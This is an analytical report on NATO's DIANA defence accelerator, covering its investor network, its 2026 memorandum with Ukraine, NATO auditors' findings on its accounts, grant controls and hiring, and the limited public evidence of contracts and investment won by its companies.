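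The screening is meant to keep out money from hostile states, which might use an investment to obtain or influence a sensitive technology. DIANA also says its investor standards promote responsible use, although it does not mention NATO's AI principles there either.

DIANA's Capital Network had 24 investors at launch, according to Disrupts' *NATO DIANA launches 24-investor Capital Network for dual-use deep-tech*. Nichols (2026) reported in *BDC is Canada’s sole entrant in investor network for NATO defence accelerator* that the Business Development Bank of Canada was the only Canadian member in September. The bank's membership may be particularly useful to Canadian companies, since Canada does not take part in the NATO Innovation Fund. But joining the network does not appear to commit an investor to funding any DIANA company.

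### The memorandum with Ukraine

On 29 October 2026, DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum of understanding at NATO headquarters. It was DIANA's first such agreement with a partner country, one that cooperates with NATO but is not a member. The Brussels Times reported that DIANA would help Ukrainian innovators with NATO's requirements, testing opportunities and obstacles to growth. In return, NATO hopes to learn from a country that has had to develop and change its weapons quickly during a war.

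The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026). According to the ministry, Ukraine and DIANA will share information, identify common needs and plan joint competitions and tests, some of them in Ukraine. Ukraine will develop a catalogue of drones, ground robots, radars and electronic warfare equipment (which jams or protects signals), and align it with NATO countries' catalogues. Each entry will include test results and the product's readiness for use. The catalogue could help DIANA avoid paying companies to develop something that Ukrainian forces already have.

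The ministry also said that joint projects would receive additional funding, but it did not give an amount or say who would pay. It did not say that Ukrainian companies could enter DIANA's yearly competition, which is for companies from NATO countries. For now, Ukrainian companies seem to have access to joint projects and testing under the memorandum, but not to places in the accelerator, which come with EUR 100,000 grants.

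## What audits and results show about how DIANA is run

NATO's auditors approved DIANA's accounts for 2023 and 2024, but both times only after DIANA corrected serious errors in them. They also found that DIANA gave companies money without checking how they spent it, and that it broke rules on hiring. There is less evidence about results. A few DIANA companies have won military contracts, but there seems to be no public total for military purchases or private investment.

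### What the auditors test

IBAN gives two opinions each year. One is on whether the accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The other is on whether DIANA spent its money on authorised purposes and followed NATO's financial and personnel rules.

An unqualified opinion, often called a clean one, is the best of four possible results. It means the auditors consider the accounts fair and saw nothing that led them to believe DIANA had misused money or broken the rules. They give a qualified opinion if they are generally satisfied but find a significant problem, and an adverse opinion if the errors are so widespread that the accounts are misleading. If they cannot reach a view, they issue a disclaimer.

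The auditors can report individual breaches and still give a clean opinion, as they did with DIANA. These audits do not assess whether DIANA achieves its purpose. IBAN also carries out performance audits, which NATO (2025) lists separately, but no performance audit of DIANA appears to be public.

### Errors in the draft accounts

IBAN issued its clean opinion on the 2024 accounts on 26 August 2025, with three "observations", its term for problems that need correcting. One concerned the accounts DIANA first submitted in March, which showed about EUR 10 million in loan proceeds that it had not received in 2024. The figure is close to what DIANA still owed on its 2023 start-up loan, so someone may have entered an old debt as new borrowing. DIANA submitted corrected accounts in June, but a few small errors remained, including an advance payment of EUR 36,882 recorded as an expense.

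The first version of DIANA's 2023 accounts arrived more than seven weeks late and contained several material errors, according to NATO's audit for that year. DIANA had put its EUR 22 million loan in the wrong part of the cash flow statement and had not disclosed that EUR 7.5 million of unspent money would remain available for a new operating system.

The auditors have found material errors in DIANA's draft accounts every year since 2022. DIANA agreed with the criticism each time. In its reply to the 2023 audit, it said its finance office was developing a full set of year-end checks, and a year later it said the office was refining them. The auditors left their recommendations from both earlier years open.

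These were mistakes of presentation, and none suggests that money went missing. Other NATO bodies also resubmitted accounts, and NATO's resource board noted that the number was growing. But after three years, DIANA seems to have relied on the auditors to catch errors that its own staff should have found.

### Grants without financial reports

The criticism of DIANA's grants is more serious. In both phases, DIANA paid companies in advance and did not require them to show how they had spent the money. The grant agreements also had no audit clause letting DIANA inspect a company's books. DIANA's staff mostly followed technical progress instead. DIANA records a grant as an expense when it pays the money out, so its accounts can be accurate even if nobody at DIANA knows what the company bought.

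DIANA did not enforce its stricter rules for money meant for testing. Companies sent DIANA their own invoices for exactly the amounts agreed beforehand, with no bill or receipt from a test centre to prove they had paid for the tests. The auditors warned that weak checks could lead to misuse or fraud, but they did not report finding either.

The auditors recommended financial reports, inspections of companies' records and proper receipts for tests. They also asked DIANA to consider adding an audit clause and paying in instalments that depended on satisfactory reports. According to NATO's 2024 audit, DIANA agreed to require financial reports in both phases and to let companies remain innovators only if they submitted these reports. DIANA explained that it had accepted a company's own invoice if the company also delivered an acceptable test report. Such a report is good evidence that a test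 took place, but not of how much the test cost.

DIANA agreed to pay grants in instalments only for Phase 2. It argued that companies in Phase 1 use the grant mainly to take part in the programme, and that it already monitors their participation.

This is a reasonable argument for paying companies in advance. Testnor, a Norwegian company that runs technology tests in the Arctic, told Science Business that the grant would help with travel between its base and its accelerator site in London. A small firm might struggle to cover such costs first and claim them back later. But attendance records cannot show whether a company spent EUR 100,000 on the programme or EUR 30,000, so the new financial reports matter more in Phase 1 than DIANA implied in its reply. DIANA expected to make these reports less detailed in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. It also said it agreed with the recommendation that included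 an audit clause, but did not mention the clause in its detailed reply. The auditors published no further response on the grants.

### Hiring and the Charter

The auditors also reviewed 39 recruitment decisions. Four temporary employees, including the chief operating officer and a challenge manager, voted on eight hiring panels that led to 14 appointments. DIANA's recruitment directive gave votes only to regular NATO civilian staff. In seven cases the managing director had a temporary employee or a contractor approve a panel's decision. In three others a senior human resources officer made the appointment alone, although NATO's rules reserve that power for the head of the organisation.

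DIANA replied that on 1 July 2023 its managing director was its only regular NATO civilian, so temporary staff had to help hire everyone else. By the end of 2024, 37 of its 65 staff were regular civilians, and DIANA said that only regular civilians had voted on hiring panels since 1 January 2025. The explanation is convincing for the early months but would be less so for a panel held late in 2024. The audit does not give the panels' dates.

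DIANA and the auditors also disagreed about who may appoint staff. DIANA regarded the managing director's signature as a formality and suggested that NATO change its rules to match what its bodies do in practice. The auditors answered that they had never asked for a signature on each appointment, and that the director could approve appointments in batches. They also said they knew of no request from DIANA to the Council for an exemption, and they left their observation unchanged.

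The Board approved some of the departures from the Charter. On 29 May 2024 it approved a challenge manager's post for an official on loan from a government, although the Charter calls for regular civilians. The official had left the job a month earlier. DIANA said it could not have run its 2023 challenges without its first two challenge managers, one on loan and one temporary. It had tried to recruit others, but the managing director told the Board in 2023 that three candidates had turned the job down because of the salary and the cost of living.

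DIANA also argued that people on loan keep the challenges close to military needs and that restricting their use would make adoption harder. The auditors accepted that DIANA could add challenge managers but held to the Charter's wording.

DIANA's published reply did not address the Board's other departure from the Charter, the appointment of a second military deputy director. The arrangement seems to have outlasted the audit, because the Government of Canada's *Canada advances defence innovation through NATO DIANA* (2026) still referred in March 2026 to Major-General Paul Peyton as military deputy director for North America. A senior officer on each side of the Atlantic may well be useful to an organisation with offices on both, but the Board could have asked the Council to change the Charter before making the appointment. It is unclear whether the Council has changed it since.

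### The 2023 contracts

DIANA has fully resolved one earlier finding, that in 2023 it chose two suppliers without competitive bidding, in deals worth up to EUR 4.9 million in total. An accelerator consortium received EUR 640,000 to prepare the curriculum for the first companies and EUR 2.34 million to teach it. An American non-profit corporation received a consulting contract worth up to EUR 1.9 million. The rules DIANA was using required competitive bidding above EUR 160,000 and a decision by the Board or Finance Committee on any exemption above EUR 800,000.

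DIANA said it had discussed the contracts openly with its Board and had taken the members' lack of objection as agreement. The auditors found no recorded approval, but acknowledged that DIANA was in transition and, from mid-September to the end of 2023, had no financial rules formally approved by its Board.

A year later the auditors checked the exemptions DIANA had made in 2024, found that all of them had been properly approved, and closed the matter. DIANA can evidently correct a weakness quickly when a clear procedure will fix it, which makes its repeated problems with its accounts harder to excuse.

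### Who was responsible

NATO's financial regulations make the head of each body responsible for sound financial management. The managing director, who was Chana throughout 2024, is therefore mainly responsible for the weak checks on grants and the irregular hiring panels. He shares responsibility for the draft accounts with the financial controller, whose office prepares them. Hirani-Driver, as acting managing director, signed the corrected 2024 accounts.

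The Board was responsible for approving the second military deputy and the loaned challenge manager. It also shares the blame for the appointments the human resources officer made, because it had approved the directive that allowed them. The managing director should have asked for a formal exemption for the 2023 contracts, and the Board should have recorded a decision.

Governments were also slow to pay their contributions. At the end of 2024, they still owed EUR 5.6 million for 2023 and EUR 1.7 million for 2024.

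No audit of the 2025 accounts appears to be public as of early December 2026. NATO released the previous audit in late November 2025, three months after the auditors finished it, so the next one may already be finished. It should show whether DIANA has introduced the financial reports it promised. That matters more now than in 2024, because Phase 1 has about doubled in size.

### Military contracts and investment

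Three contracts between DIANA companies and defence ministries or their agencies are well enough documented to describe:

| Company | Customer | What the contract covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobster Robotics | Dutch Ministry of Defence | Scout autonomous underwater vehicles | DSEI Gateway |
| MyLanguage | British Ministry of Defence | Pilot trials of an offline translator | NATO DIANA |
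| HonuWorx | Canada's defence research agency | An engineering study for deeper underwater operation | NATO DIANA |

Only the Dutch contract looks like a purchase of equipment, and neither its value nor the number of vehicles is public. The ten companies in the Decision Superiority competition do not belong in the table yet, because NATO commands have not committed to buying their software.

The real number of contracts is almost certainly higher than three, which would be a poor result for the roughly 117 companies in the first two cohorts. Appathurai told DSEI Gateway in October 2025 that companies had signed "a range of contracts" with governments, and that large defence contractors had bought some of the companies or were working with them, but he gave no totals. The Board may have better figures, since the Executive is supposed to report to it on performance.

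The record on investment is even less complete. DIANA has publicised its investor network but does not seem to have published how much its companies have raised. Some of them need help with finance. PeK Automotive, a Slovenian maker of unmanned ground vehicles in the 2026 cohort, told Science Business that two banks closed its accounts when it started working on defence. An introduction to a willing investor could help such a company more than the grant, but it would be hard to count the introduction as a result until someone invested.

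### How much of this DIANA caused

Companies that win contracts after joining DIANA may have won them without it, because those that can get into such a competitive programme are more likely than most to find customers and investors anyway. Fossa Systems, a Spanish satellite company in the 2026 cohort, already earned around 80% of its revenue from defence when it joined. Testnor had recently been part of a consortium selected for European Defence Fund money. DIANA will deserve only part of the credit if either company wins a large military order in 2027.

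DIANA's contribution is clearest for MyLanguage and HonuWorx, because the customers asked DIANA for help and DIANA awarded the contracts. UK Defence Journal's *NATO DIANA awards first allied R&D contract to Scottish firm* reports that HonuWorx had also worked with end users and technical experts in Dartmouth, Nova Scotia, which makes it more plausible that the programme led to the Canadian contract. Britain and Canada might still have found other suppliers without DIANA. DIANA's part in the Lobster Robotics contract is much harder to judge, since DSEI Gateway reported only that the company won it after doing well in the programme.

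There is also evidence of technical progress. NATO credits DIANA's mentoring, and testing at the Estonian Aviation Academy, with helping the British company Cogitat move from level 4 to level 7 on the technology readiness scale. That is roughly the step from laboratory testing to a prototype working in realistic conditions. One of Cogitat's founders said that before joining, he had not thought such rapid progress possible. His account is useful because it is specific about what changed and where the testing took place, but NATO chose it to promote the programme.

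Founders may not be able to separate DIANA's effect on their companies from that of other programmes. Wired-Gov's *A UK Perspective on NATO DIANA's Mission Track Programme* reports that James Thomas of JET Connectivity credited both DIANA and VTT's Dual-Use Launchpad in Finland for his company's progress.

DIANA could use its own records to produce much better evidence of its effect on companies. Its evaluators score every proposal, so it could compare how many contracts were later signed and how much money was raised by companies that narrowly won a place and those that narrowly missed one. The two groups would be similar at the start, so DIANA would probably have caused any large difference between them. No such comparison appears to be public.

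### Criticism and DIANA's answers

Detailed independent criticism of DIANA is scarce. DSEI Gateway reported that unnamed critics thought DIANA had brought too few new products to market and to users. Appathurai responded by citing the contracts and company sales already mentioned, along with improvements in technology readiness. His own measure, how quickly companies win contracts, is sensible, but DIANA has not published the figures outsiders would need to apply it.

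The two contracts that DIANA awarded for governments give a rough idea of how quickly it works. MyLanguage and HonuWorx both entered the programme in January 2025, and DIANA announced the first contract after 11 months and the second after 15. This is quick for military procurement, but the contracts were for a trial and a study, whereas NATO's 24-month target is for getting technology into service.

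Companies have made a milder complaint about the size of the grants. Fossa's chief executive, Julian Fernandez, told Science Business that the money was not very relevant to a company at its stage. He joined for NATO's backing and access to military users, and expected "a big process" before those contacts became substantial business. Other companies in the article also valued the contacts more than the money. Better access to buyers might therefore do more for adoption than bigger grants, at least for established companies.

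DIANA agrees that buying is the harder problem. Its general legal adviser, Thomas McSorley, said that nobody doubted the technology or the funding existed and that "the real challenge is connecting supply and demand" (Brainport Eindhoven's *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* (2025)). DIANA's main answer is the Rapid Adoption Service, and it has also advertised for four adoption officers, two in London and one each in Halifax and Tallinn (NATO DIANA).

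These measures can make buying easier, but DIANA cannot make a defence ministry place an order, because each country keeps its own budget and decides what its forces need. It is fair to expect the managing director to choose companies whose products several countries want and to publish what happens to them, but not to blame the director for every successful prototype that nobody buys.

NATO put adoption first among the challenges facing the next managing director. The vacancy notice also makes the director responsible for following NATO's financial and personnel regulations, which the auditors found DIANA had not fully followed. Yet NATO listed experience of managing budgets or programmes worth millions of euros as desirable rather than essential.
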